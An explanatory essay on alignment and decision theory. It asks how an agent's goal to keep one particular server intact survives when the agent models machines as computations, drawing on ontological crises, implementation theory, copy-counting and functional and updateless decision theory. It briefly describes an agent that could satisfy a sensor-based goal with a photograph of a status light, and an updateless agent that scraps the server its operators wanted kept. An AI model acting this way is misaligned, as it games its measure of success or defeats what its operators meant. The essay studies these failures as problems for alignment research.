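# What happens to goals about particular physical objects when an agent models things as computations

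## What is a goal about one particular machine?

A goal about a particular physical object is one whose success depends on what happens to that object, whatever happens to others like it. A guard who has to protect one painting fails if it burns, even if a perfect copy hangs in the next room. Engineers can also give an artificial agent such a goal, for instance to keep one server in a data centre intact. Problems begin when the agent changes how it describes the world. If it starts to describe the world as computations, and counts the same computation on two servers as one thing, its description may contain nothing that corresponds to the server its engineers had in mind. The relevant work comes from decision theory, the philosophy of reference (how words and thoughts pick out things) and AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend).

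*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent as any person or thing that acts in order to achieve a goal. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses a delivery drone to separate an agent's goal from its beliefs. The drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with a harmless goal, it is dangerous if its map labels a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic. The map is part of the drone's world model, also called its ontology, which is the set of things and states the agent uses to describe the world. In Levine's formal version, the model includes rules for which states produce which observations and how each action changes the state. The goal is a utility function, which gives each state or history of the world a number for how well it meets the goal. The agent picks the course of action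 with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely its world model makes each history. This doesn't assume that a drone has an inner life. Levine, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, defends talk of goals as a useful way to describe and predict what AI agents do.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an observer could extract from the agent's choices alone. The theorem doesn't specify the terms in which the agent frames that model. Levine's definitions assume that the agent's beliefs change within a fixed world model. Levine concedes in a footnote that this is somewhat unrealistic, since real agents also revise the model itself. Problems with goals about particular objects start when an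 agent makes such revisions.

The problem needs one more distinction, which comes from philosophy. Types are kinds of thing that can occur many times, and tokens are the particular occurrences. Liebesman introduces the distinction in *Types and Tokens*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two word types and four word tokens. Likewise, three Honda Civics are three token cars and one type of car. Charles Sanders Peirce, who introduced the terms in 1906, described a token object as one that is "in some single place at any one instant of time", which fits a server well enough.

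People often use the same word for a particular object and for a kind of object. A factory that makes only Civics makes, in one sense, exactly one car. A company that runs the same billing software on two computers has, in the same sense, one billing server. An agent told to "keep the server running" then has to work out whether its operators meant a particular computer or the software, whichever computer runs it.

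### Two machines and three goals

Two machines, A and B, run the same program P on the same inputs. P is a type, and its runs on A and B are two instances of it. An instance is one physical run of a computation, on one machine at one time. The agent's operators tell it to keep machine A intact.

The variable a is 1 if machine A is intact and 0 if it is not, and b is defined the same way for machine B. A state of the world is then one of four pairs (a, b). For simplicity, suppose that an intact machine runs P and a broken one runs nothing. The operators' goal is the utility function U(a, b) = a, which does not depend on b.

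Two other goals sound similar. One is to keep program P running somewhere, measured by max(a, b), the larger of a and b. The other is to keep as many machines as possible, measured by a + b.

| State (a, b) | Keep machine A intact: a | Keep P running somewhere: max(a, b) | Keep as many machines as possible: a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) both intact | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) only A intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
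| (0, 1) only B intact | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) neither intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are three different goals. Levine restates a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which says that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions, only one utility function fits those preferences, apart from changes of scale (multiplying every number by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them). No change of scale turns one column of the table into another.

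In practice, an agent can act for a long time without showing which of the three goals it has. The columns for a and max(a, b) differ only in the row where B alone survives, and all three goals give an agent some reason to keep A in repair. The difference shows if both machines start to fail and there is only one spare part. An agent with the goal U = a puts the part in A, while agents with the other two goals have no reason to prefer either machine.

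Showing the difference between max(a, b) and a + b requires a gamble. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Dai (2009) imagines 100 identical simulations of humanity running in step on servers whose owners have nearly run out of money. The owners can keep one simulation for certain, or they can stake what they have on a bet that has a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and otherwise loses every one. Somebody who adds up copies, as a + b does, is indifferent, because the expected number of surviving copies is one either way. Somebody who only wants at least one copy to survive, as with max(a, b), takes the sure copy. Dai would take it too, and guesses that most people would.

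A reader replied to Dai that each of the hundred simulations has a 1 per cent chance of survival under either option, which is right if the owners choose the survivor at random. If they announce which server they will keep, the chance of survival under the safe option rises to 1 for the simulation on that server and falls to 0 for the others. The figures for the other two goals don't change, so information about which copy is which matters only to a goal about one particular copy.

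### Why describe the world by its computations?

An agent can still have good reasons to use a description that leaves that information out, and the plainest is that it makes prediction easier. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. They may differ in design, but anyone who sees one of them answer 6288 + 1048 with 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will give the same answer. Similarly, an agent that has worked out what P does on some input knows what machines A and B will both do, without having to model two sets of circuits.

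Agents with limited memory have to simplify like this all the time. According to LessWrong's *Ontology identification*, a reference page on an online forum about rationality and AI, a realistic agent would think about wings when it did aerodynamics and about atoms when it did chemistry. It would probably also find a more efficient way to represent the objects in its goal long before it discovered any new physics. So an agent could start modelling things as computations just because doing so is more efficient, without any scientific discovery.

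An agent may also have to reason about copies of itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) study agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so the world has room for copies of it. In their example, two robots, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2, run the same source code and have had the same experiences. Emmy Model 1 may wonder whether she should act as though her decisions control both robots. She can hardly ask this without describing the other robot as a second run of her own program.

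Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, took this much further and proposed that an agent treat the whole physical universe as a program that calls the agent's own code as a subroutine. The agent finds every place where the call occurs and chooses the output that makes the program run as the agent prefers. This requires translating preferences about the physical universe into preferences about how a program executes, and Dai listed doing this faithfully as a major open problem.

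The most ambitious reason for defining goals in terms of computations is to make them outlast a change of physics. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, observe that a machine built to make paperclips might benefit from modelling the universe as quantum fields. Its goal would then be stated in terms that its best physics doesn't use. The basic states of the world differ from one physical theory to another, but the list of programs that a computer could run, and of the outputs they might have, stays the same. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach value to computations that the physical world realises.

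Only one of these reasons, the wish for goals that survive new physics, is also a reason for designers to give an agent goals about computations instead of machines. An agent can use a single entry for the sum to predict both calculators and still record which one is in Paris and which is in Tokyo. Likewise, Emmy can know that two robots share her code and still know which of them is by the door.

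### Three kinds of merging

An agent merges instances of a computation when it treats several of them as one thing. It can do this when making decisions, describing the world, or assigning value, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish these three cases.

Merging in deciding means that the agent treats its choice as settling what every copy of it does. If machines A and B both ran the agent's program, it would choose once, for both. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory works this way. Using Peirce's terms, they say that their agent intervenes on the type of its action, while a more traditional causal agent intervenes on the token. This doesn't change the agent's utility function. In their opening example, two twins reason identically in separate rooms, and each reasons for both of them but counts only the money she herself will receive. They also quote the philosopher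 James Joyce, who says that decision theories should not be seen "as offering competing theories of value".

Merging in the world model turns states that differ only in which machine runs P into one state. The agent no longer distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1), which leaves three states: P runs twice, P runs once, P runs nowhere. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, treats changes in a model's level of detail as a broad category of their own among the ways a new model can fail to fit an old goal. A utility function carries over unchanged to the smaller model only if it gave the same value to all the states that the agent merged. In the table, max(a, b) and a + b meet this condition because each gives 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The function U = a gives 1 and 0, so it has no single value for the state "P runs once". Even a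 + b would not carry over to a still coarser model that records only whether P runs at all, because that model merges a state worth 2 with two states worth 1.

When the merging is in what the agent values, only computations count towards its utility. The agent may know exactly which machine is which, but its utility doesn't depend on which machine runs a computation. In an example from the discussion of Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent cares about the experience of seeing a red room, and it doesn't matter where the copy of the agent is when it sees the room.

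People who agree on the physics still dispute whether identical copies should count once. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in identical states. He takes them to be two distinct lumps of matter with the same pattern, and argues that they ground two experiences rather than one. Dai's intuition about the simulations leans instead towards the view that extra copies add little. Bostrom's argument doesn't support caring about machine A in particular, because counting both copies moves the goal from max(a, b) towards a + b, and neither function gives A priority over B.

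An agent can merge at any one of these points without merging at the others. The twin in the separate room merges only when she decides. An inventory agent that classifies machines by the software they run merges in its world model, though it may have no copies of itself and so nothing to merge when it decides. Kosoy and Appel's agents keep physical states in their hypotheses about the world and drop them only when they compute a loss, the reverse of a utility.

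What happens to the instruction to keep machine A intact therefore depends on where the agent merges the two machines. If it merges them in its decision-making, its goal is still U = a, though it may act on that goal differently. If it merges them in its values, it has a different goal. If it merges them in its world model, U = a becomes partly undefined, because the model no longer separates the machines. Someone, or some procedure inside the agent, still has to complete the definition. The merging alone doesn't make the agent indifferent to which machine is which, since it doesn't turn U = a into max(a, b) or a + b.

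### The ontological crisis

De Blanc uses the term "ontological crisis" for the general problem, in which an agent's goal is not defined in its new world model and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on the movement of atoms, because temperature does. When the agent adopts a more accurate quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it is no longer obvious how good any given state is. A human parallel from LessWrong is a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a set of motives that made sense only under the old beliefs.

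One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, since the possible sequences of readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and sensor readings are only a proxy for those effects. For machine A, the proxy might be a camera's view of a status light, and an agent that cared only about the camera image could satisfy its goal with a photograph of the light.

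De Blanc then proposed a method for translating old utility functions into new models. There is some reason to hope this can work for temperature, because a quantum model is richer than a classical one and should contain something that behaves like temperature. But the merged model of machines A and B has less detail than the model it replaces. An agent cannot tell from the state "P runs once" which machine remains.

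## When do two machines run the same computation?

An agent that merges machines A and B assumes that they run the same computation. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, points out that most physical systems carry out more than one abstract computation, so several descriptions of the same system can be correct. A and B may therefore run the same computation at one level of description and not at another. Suppose A runs P, a billing program that turns a customer's usage record into an invoice. A also runs an operating system, a clock and a program that writes logs. B may match A in some of these and not in others.

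### Tests of sameness, from coarse to fine

Under the coarsest test, two machines run the same computation if they would give the same output for every input. Chalmers describes two programs that pass this test but have almost nothing else in common. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. An agent that only needs to predict outputs can use a single entry for both programs, but it would go wrong if it used that entry to predict how much electricity they need.

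A stricter test requires the same algorithm, meaning the same method of getting from input to output. How strict this is depends on how much detail counts as part of the method. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training neural networks. Adam is a version of it with a particular schedule for updating the network, and a working implementation of Adam must also specify details such as the learning rate. Two programs that run Adam with different learning rates therefore run the same algorithm at one level of detail and different algorithms at a finer level.

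Identical source code removes most of that freedom because it fixes what both machines would do on any input, including any mistakes, as long as the hardware works. But two servers with the same code may be billing different customers, so an agent that wants to know what they are doing now has to compare their inputs too. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, copies of a mind stay identical without influencing each other because they are deterministic (chance plays no part in what they do) and have the same algorithms and inputs. Machines A and B meet these conditions for P.

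Whether two runs have the same inputs depends on how much of the code we count as the program. If P printed the machine's network address at the foot of each invoice, the address would be one of its inputs, and the runs on A and B would no longer match. But the runs of the subroutine that adds up the charges would still match, because it doesn't receive the address.

The finest-grained test compares the sequence of internal states. A and B pass if we compare only P's variables, since the running total takes the same values in the same order on both. They fail if we compare the whole machines, because their clocks drift apart, their addresses differ, and their logs record different times. Even P's variables can be stored in different places. Chalmers notes that a computer with virtual memory keeps a value wherever it has free space and uses a pointer to find it. So the two machines as wholes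 perform different computations, although many subroutines inside them go through identical steps.

| What has to match | Do machines A and B pass? | What an agent that understands A can predict about B |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output function | Yes, for P | Its output on any given input |
| Algorithm | Yes, for P | The main steps by which it gets there |
| Source code | Yes, for P | Its behaviour on any given input, mistakes included |
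| Source code and inputs | Yes for P, no for the whole machine | The output of its current run of P |
| Sequence of internal states | Yes for P's variables, no for the whole machine | Every step of its current run of P |

An agent can't tell from any of these matches whether machine B is intact, and a closer match wouldn't help. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) reserves "duplication" for cases in which one system reproduces another's physical make-up as well as its organisation. A duplicate of machine A in this sense would still be a second server in another slot of the rack, so a leak could ruin it without damaging the original. The tests justify merging the agent's predictions about what A and B compute, but not merging the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which different machines survive.

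### Could a rock run program P?

All these tests assume that there is a clear answer to whether a machine runs a program at all. On the usual view, a physical system implements, or runs, a computation if some mapping pairs its physical states with the computation's states so that both go through the same transitions. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, calls this the Standard Position. On machine A, the engineers' mapping might pair a high voltage with 1 and a low voltage with 0. But the Standard Position hardly limits which mappings count.

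The philosopher John Searle drew the conclusion that a wall runs WordStar, a word-processing program. A wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, and Searle thought it almost certain that some pattern in all this activity has the same structure as the electrical activity in a computer running WordStar. Searle didn't identify the pattern. Hilary Putnam had already given a recipe for constructing one in 1988. It uses a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited list of states and rules for which state follows which. Take an automaton that alternates between states X and Y, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

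1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences such as radiation and gravity keep changing it.
2. Call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second s₂, and so on up to s₇.
3. Let "X" stand for being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "Y" for being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. The rock now goes through X, Y, X, Y, X, Y, X, exactly as the automaton does.

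Putnam's recipe works for any automaton that takes no input, and P becomes one when its inputs are fixed. If his mappings count, an agent could destroy both machines and still achieve the goal of keeping P running somewhere, because a rock would also be running P. The goal of keeping machine A intact doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on what A computes.

Chalmers replies that the mapping must also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. With slightly different surroundings, the rock might have gone from s₁ into some state other than s₂. Putnam's mapping also leaves out any state of the automaton that didn't occur during those seven minutes. He matched only a trace, the record of a single run. Machine A does better because, if the customer had made twice as many calls, P would have taken a different path and produced a larger invoice.

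Chalmers then finds that this reply is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably runs through a sequence of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and each new dial setting starts a fresh sequence that can stand for states the actual run missed. The rock then implements every automaton that takes no inputs, even under the stricter requirement. For automata with inputs, an object also needs the right outputs and a record of every input so far. But the program that always outputs zero has the same outputs as the prime-tester, so adding a dial and a recorder to it makes it a prime-tester by this definition.

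To avoid such results, Chalmers turns to combinatorial-state automata, which have more internal structure. Each state is a list of components, like the cells of a computer's memory, and each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The system must respond correctly to any combination of component values, including combinations that never occur. A fake could do this only if every component carried a record of the whole previous state. With three components, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, which is impossible for a real rock. Chalmers concedes that such fakes remain logically possible and that the definition needs a further condition to exclude them.

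Sprevak argues that the account still doesn't block the triviality arguments. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up the claim that every object implements every automaton, and defends the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. Chalmers had already accepted that Putnam's recipe matches a trace, so the disagreement is about whether matching a trace is enough to implement a computation. It isn't enough for a billing program, because a device that replayed a recording of P's variables would match machine A's trace for one customer but then produce the same invoice for every other customer.

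Neural networks are a harder test of Chalmers's reply. Researchers check whether a network runs a given algorithm by changing values inside the network and seeing whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm, so their method already includes the "what if" cases that Chalmers asks for. The method also needs a map from the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if these maps can be arbitrarily complicated then, under fairly weak assumptions, there is a perfect map from any network to any algorithm for its task. The paper even reports perfect scores for language models with random, untrained weights, on a task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but the definition gives no reason for that restriction.

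Geiger and colleagues accept even very contrived maps as implementation in a minimal sense. They deny that such maps explain much, because a good explanation should help people predict what the system will do with untried inputs. Putnam's rock fails this test because somebody must work out the states of P before using them to label the rock's states, so nobody could learn the next invoice by watching the rock. An agent that describes the world by its computations to make better predictions can therefore ignore mappings like the rock's, and it can use the mapping the engineers of A and B intended. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that once the context settles how to regard a system, a claim about what it computes is as non-trivial as anyone could reasonably want.

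An agent that values computations has a harder problem, because its success shouldn't depend on how somebody describes the world. Philosophers of mind have the same problem and haven't solved it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses Putnam's argument to object that if any physical system can implement any computation, computational theories of consciousness make rocks, clouds and the economy conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) looks for computational structure that doesn't depend on an observer. The forum post *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* calls implementation "still an unsolved technical problem", although its author expects a simple solution to exist. Chalmers's conditions can distinguish a server from a rock, but they are not yet exact enough to write into a utility function.

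### Is there a fact about how many copies are running?

Even when P is clearly running, it may be unclear how many times. Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a podcast interview, asked Kosoy whether an agent should treat a universe with ten copies of itself differently from a universe with one. Kosoy answered that the number of copies isn't well defined, and gave a series of cases:

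- Two servers in different rooms run the same program. This looks like two copies.
- The two servers stand next to each other in one room. This still looks like two.
- A single computer computes every byte twice, to guard against random errors from cosmic rays. Now it is hard to say.
- A computer runs the program through thicker wires. It would be odd to count more copies because there is more copper.

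Kosoy finds no clear boundary in this series and concludes that "there's no such thing as number of copies". A program either runs with a given input or doesn't, or perhaps runs with some probability. Kosoy's theory has a formal test for whether a program runs, the bridge transform, which doesn't yield a count. Runs with different inputs are still distinct, so an agent that sees a red room is distinct from its copy that sees a green one.

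The conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of a clear boundary alone. Nobody can say exactly how deep a dip has to be to separate two mountains, but Everest and Ben Nevis are still two mountains. There is also a candidate for the boundary. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires and splits it in four steps. First, signals pass along ordinary wires. Second, he imagines a plane that divides each wire lengthwise, which no current happens to cross. Third, he inserts a thin sheet of insulation along that plane. Fourth, he cuts through the insulation and moves the halves far apart.

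Bostrom places the change at the insulation, because imagining a plane changes nothing and moving two insulated halves apart only adds distance. Before the insulation goes in, current would flow around an obstacle in one half by passing through the other, so the halves can't compute separately. Afterwards, each half would respond to its own inputs whatever happened in the other.

This answers most of Kosoy's cases. A computer with thick wires runs one copy, and two servers run two, whether or not they are in the same room. For the machine that computes every byte twice, the answer depends on the wiring. Bostrom describes a circuit with two of every basic component, in which the outputs of each pair join before they reach the next pair. This circuit doesn't produce a second experience, because its two halves never work independently for longer than one operation, which is far too simple to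 support an experience. If the halves ran separately for long stretches and compared results only at the end, the same reasoning would count two runs for those stretches. Machines A and B are an easy case, because someone could give B a different usage record without changing anything on A.

Bostrom's boundary is also blurred. Suppose the insulation lets current through at random, and someone gradually lowers the probability of this from one to zero. Bostrom thinks there may then be a fractional number of identical experiences, such as 1.78. Kosoy might conclude that counting no longer makes sense here, but giving up on counting doesn't get rid of the in-between cases. A similar one arises with a single computer whose parts are unreliable but happen, by luck, to do everything right, because it is a matter of degree whether such a machine runs its program or only mimics it. *Consciousness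 in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, still includes this kind of splitting, because some people find it hard to believe that slicing a computer in two could produce a second experience.

The goals in the running example make sense however this dispute is resolved, because they refer to machines. Operators can count the servers in a rack without knowing how to count computations, so a + b makes sense even if Kosoy is right, though a goal that adds up runs of P would not. Even if Kosoy is wrong, that goal could differ from a + b, because one machine can run P twice by switching between two runs. U = a requires no counting, only a difference between A and B.

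### Do duplicates add value?

Even if P runs twice, the second run may add no value. Bostrom's argument for counting duplicates concerns conscious brains. If identical brains shared a single experience, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and would not be wrong on that account. Bostrom finds this implausible. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, because every possible human brain state then probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could cause any new pain.

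Bostrom also argues that identical experiences count separately, using an example about measurement. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe a few observers will mistakenly measure 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is evidence that the true temperature is 2.7 because far more observers get that reading than 3.1, and this comparison works only if we count each observer's experience, even when it is identical to another's.

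In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, a critic who signed only as Bruno called the argument from an infinite universe "wishful thinking". That seems fair, since a view can be true even if it makes ethics pointless. The argument from evidence is stronger, but it relies on counting as a guide to what an observer should expect. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) questions this with the case of a person with infinitely many copies, each slightly less like the original than the one before. It is hard to see how every copy could get an equal share of the probability.

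Readers of *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* disagreed about the choice it poses between saving one of 100 copies for certain and taking a 1 per cent chance of saving all 100. One reader attributed the preference for the certain survivor to ordinary caution. Someone replied that people are cautious with money because their first 100 dollars are worth more to them than their last 100, so anyone who is cautious about copies for the same reason already assumes that extra copies are worth less.

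Another comment describes the same case with 50 more copies, which somebody richer will keep running whatever happens. If all that matters is that at least one copy survives, the owners of the original 100 might as well switch them all off and enjoy the money. The commenter thought this worse than either of the original options, which suggests that extra copies have some value. On the other side, a reader imagined nine identical Bobs and one Alice, where eight of the ten have to die, and thought it obvious that the eight should be Bobs. But somebody who values both variety and the number of copies would agree, so the example doesn't show that extra Bobs are worthless.

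None of this is easy to apply to a billing program. P presumably feels nothing, and a second run is useful to its owners mainly as a backup. How much they value that run depends on their goal and can't be worked out from a theory of computation.

Recent work on AI consciousness still has to decide what to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) finds individual AI systems difficult to count when they aren't tied to particular hardware or when people can clone them, and considers counting basic operations instead. This avoids questions of identity, but a machine that computes every byte twice would get about twice the count. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) uses physical history. If a system splits into two with identical information, the paper treats them as distinct candidates for consciousness, provided that each has its own physical lineage. By that standard,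 A and B would be two things even if their contents matched exactly, and an agent that kept track of their histories could still tell which server its operators meant.

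## Does deciding as one computation change the goal?

An agent can keep separate records of machines A and B and still treat its own decision as a single event that happens on both. Suppose a repair agent runs on both machines with the same code and inputs. Both copies will reach the same conclusion, so it seems odd for either to plan as though the other might do something else. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and the later functional decision theory both start from this observation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) contrasts a causal reasoner, which considers which physical action would lead to the best outcome, with a functional reasoner, which considers which output of its decision function would. The decision function is the rule that takes the agent's beliefs, goal and observations and returns an action.

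### Choosing an output instead of an action

A causal reasoner on machine A imagines changing its own action and follows the physical effects. It holds everything else fixed, including what the copy on machine B does, because no signal passes between them. A functional reasoner follows the slogan in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." It imagines the decision function returning something different, so both copies' actions change together.

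Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the copies subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on it in this sense, whether or not either affects the other. The answers of a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are linked this way. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are not linked, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

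A functional reasoner makes its choice in four steps:

1. It draws a graph of what depends on what. One node stands for the output of its decision function on its present inputs, with arrows to the action of every copy.
2. For each available action, it sets that node to the action and recalculates everything downstream. It leaves the rest of the graph alone.
3. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability in the imagined world, and adds up the results.
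4. It takes the action with the highest total.

A causal reasoner follows the same steps, with the same utility function in step 3, but sets the node for its own physical action. Levinstein and Soares also define outcomes so that two outcomes are identical only if the agent is indifferent between them. An agent with the goal U = a prefers (1, 0), where only A survives, to (0, 1), where only B does. The two states are therefore different outcomes under this definition, however many copies of the agent there are.

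### Two copies repair machine A

Suppose machine A develops a fault and each copy controls half of the repair. Both copies receive the same fault report, and each has to follow procedure x or procedure y without consulting the other. Both have the goal U = a, which refers to machine A no matter which machine the copy itself runs on. The chance that A survives depends on both choices:

| | Other copy chooses x | Other copy chooses y |
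|---|---|---|
| **One copy chooses x** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **One copy chooses y** | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A causal reasoner needs to estimate the probability q that the other copy chooses x. If the reasoner chooses x, A survives with probability 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q). If the reasoner chooses y, A survives with probability 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q). The first probability is larger when q is above 4/11, or about 36 per cent. If both copies start with an estimate of 30 per cent, each calculates a survival probability of 0.41 for x and 0.48 for y. Both therefore choose y, and A survives with probability 0.6.

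More reflection would not help the copies. Levinstein and Soares describe James Joyce's refinement of causal decision theory, in which an agent treats its own leanings as evidence about what it will do and revises its estimates until they settle. Here, a copy that leans towards y becomes more confident that it will choose y, and so more confident that the other copy will too, which makes y look even better.

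An agent that decides as one function ignores the two cells in which the copies differ, so it compares 0.9 with 0.6 and picks x. A change of decision theory can therefore change what the agent does to machine A without changing its goal.

The goal is still about A even when an agent treats its copies' choices as one choice. Suppose that machine B always breaks if both copies follow x and always survives if both follow y, and compare three agents that all decide this way. An agent with the goal U = a still compares 0.9 with 0.6 and picks x. An agent that only wants P to run somewhere, with the goal max(a, b), compares 0.9 with 1 and picks y. An agent that wants as many machines as possible, with the goal a + b, compares 0.9 with 1.6 and also picks y.

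### Machine A in a run of a world program

Dai's theory leads to the same choice in a different way, and it is more explicit about what the utility function applies to. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) formalizes the theory using a list of world programs, each of which might be a complete description of the universe. Each program has a set of possible execution histories, where a history is a record of everything the program does when it runs. The utility function U assigns a number to every combination E of histories, one for each program. A "mathematical intuition" M gives the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned output Y on input X. The expected utility of Y on X is the sum of M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over all combinations E.

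For the repair, take ten world programs with equal weight, which differ only in some hidden facts about the condition of machine A. If both copies follow x, A survives in nine of the programs. If both follow y, it survives in six, and if they differ, in two. Each program calls the agent's code, S, twice with the same fault report, once for each machine. The agent then works as follows:

1. It looks inside each program and finds both calls to S.
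2. It supposes that S returns x, and works out how each program would run.
3. It counts the runs in which A ends up intact. There are nine, each with a weight of one tenth, so x scores 0.9.
4. It does the same for y, which scores 0.6, and returns x.

The two calls have the same input and so return the same output. Runs with mismatched procedures never come up.

Deciding as one computation would be awkward if the repair needed one copy to cut the power while the other kept the fan running. Whatever decision theory they follow, identical copies that make no random choices can divide the work this way only if their inputs differ, though a different network address is enough. Dai's improved version, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "cut the power if the address is A's, and run the fan if it is B's". Each copy then looks up the output for its own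 input. So copies that decide as one function can still know which machine they are on and act on it.

Step 3 is harder when the programs describe real physics. The agent could count the runs in which A survives because the ten toy programs had a variable, a, for it to read. A program for real physics would have no such variable. Its history might list the values of quantum fields, and the utility function would need a rule for finding one particular server among them. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, a forum post, observes that it seems difficult to detect humans or even paperclips in the history of an arbitrary physics program. One comment on the post suggests an exercise for anyone who doubts this. It uses the Game of Life, a grid world whose cells switch on and off by simple rules, where people have built patterns that work as computers. The exercise is to run one of these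 computers for a while, then try to extract the contents of its memory with a hex editor, a tool that displays a file's raw bytes.

To avoid this difficulty, the post suggests that the designer pick a string of bits that describes the desired thing and tell the agent to make that string more probable under the universal prior, a probability distribution over all finite strings. The agent no longer needs to find the object in any physics program, but its goal is now about a pattern. A string that described P's data on machine A would describe P's data on machine B equally well, so the goal would fail to distinguish between them from the moment it was written.

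*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* raises a similar problem for goals stated in a simple model of the world. An updateless agent with such a goal would care about anything that a sufficiently simple decoding rule could translate into that model's terms. A simple rule for finding servers that run P would find both A and B. To pick out A alone, the rule also needs a fact that is true only of A, such as its place in the rack.

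So the framework in *Towards a New Decision Theory* allows a goal about machine A, but the designers still have to specify which difference between A and B matters.

### When an updateless agent scraps machine A

The word "updateless" refers to another feature of Dai's theory, which is harder to reconcile with the goal than the merging of copies is. Most agents stop caring about a possible world once they have seen that they aren't in it. An updateless agent gives each world program a weight that doesn't change with what it observes. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. A fair coin lands heads, and a predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, provided it expected the agent to pay on heads. An agent that considers only the world it observes keeps the $100. An updateless agent pays if the predictor is reliable enough,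 because a policy of paying does better on average across both worlds.

A case about machine A can have the same structure. Suppose that if a fair coin lands heads, a supplier asks the agent to hand over A for scrap. If the agent refuses, A survives with probability 0.3. If the coin lands tails, A also survives with probability 0.3, but the supplier raises this to 0.9 if it correctly predicts that the agent would have handed A over on heads. A policy of handing A over keeps it intact with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, while a policy of refusing gives 0.3. An agent that follows the better policy therefore hands A over to be scrapped when the coin lands heads, even though its only goal is to keep A intact.

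The agent's utility function hasn't changed, since it gave weight to A's survival in both worlds from the start. But operators who watched their server leave on a lorry would probably say they had meant A's survival in the actual world. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of functional decision theory, too, a new observation changes which output of the function the agent is choosing but doesn't remove the worlds in which it would have observed something else.

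Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, rejects this part of the theory. He says he intrinsically cares only about the real world, and that it would be a mistake to pretend his preferences were different. This objection seems right for a goal about one physical machine, because the operators asked for a server, not for a good average over servers that might have existed.

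### Is the agent an algorithm?

Under both theories, an agent can naturally think of itself as something that can be in two places. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says, "You're all your copies at once." *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, addressed to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that influence over a distant copy seems magical only because people take "you" to mean a single physical instance of their algorithm. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, one participant says that basically anyone who has thought about it much agrees that you control the policy of agents who sufficiently resemble you.

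DiGiovanni finds this confidence puzzling. He doesn't accept that a copy of him is him, and he regards algorithms as abstractions people use to represent physical processes. He also points out that an agent can cooperate with its copies without identifying with an algorithm. It only has to reason evidentially, by asking how good the outcome is likely to be given that it makes a certain choice.

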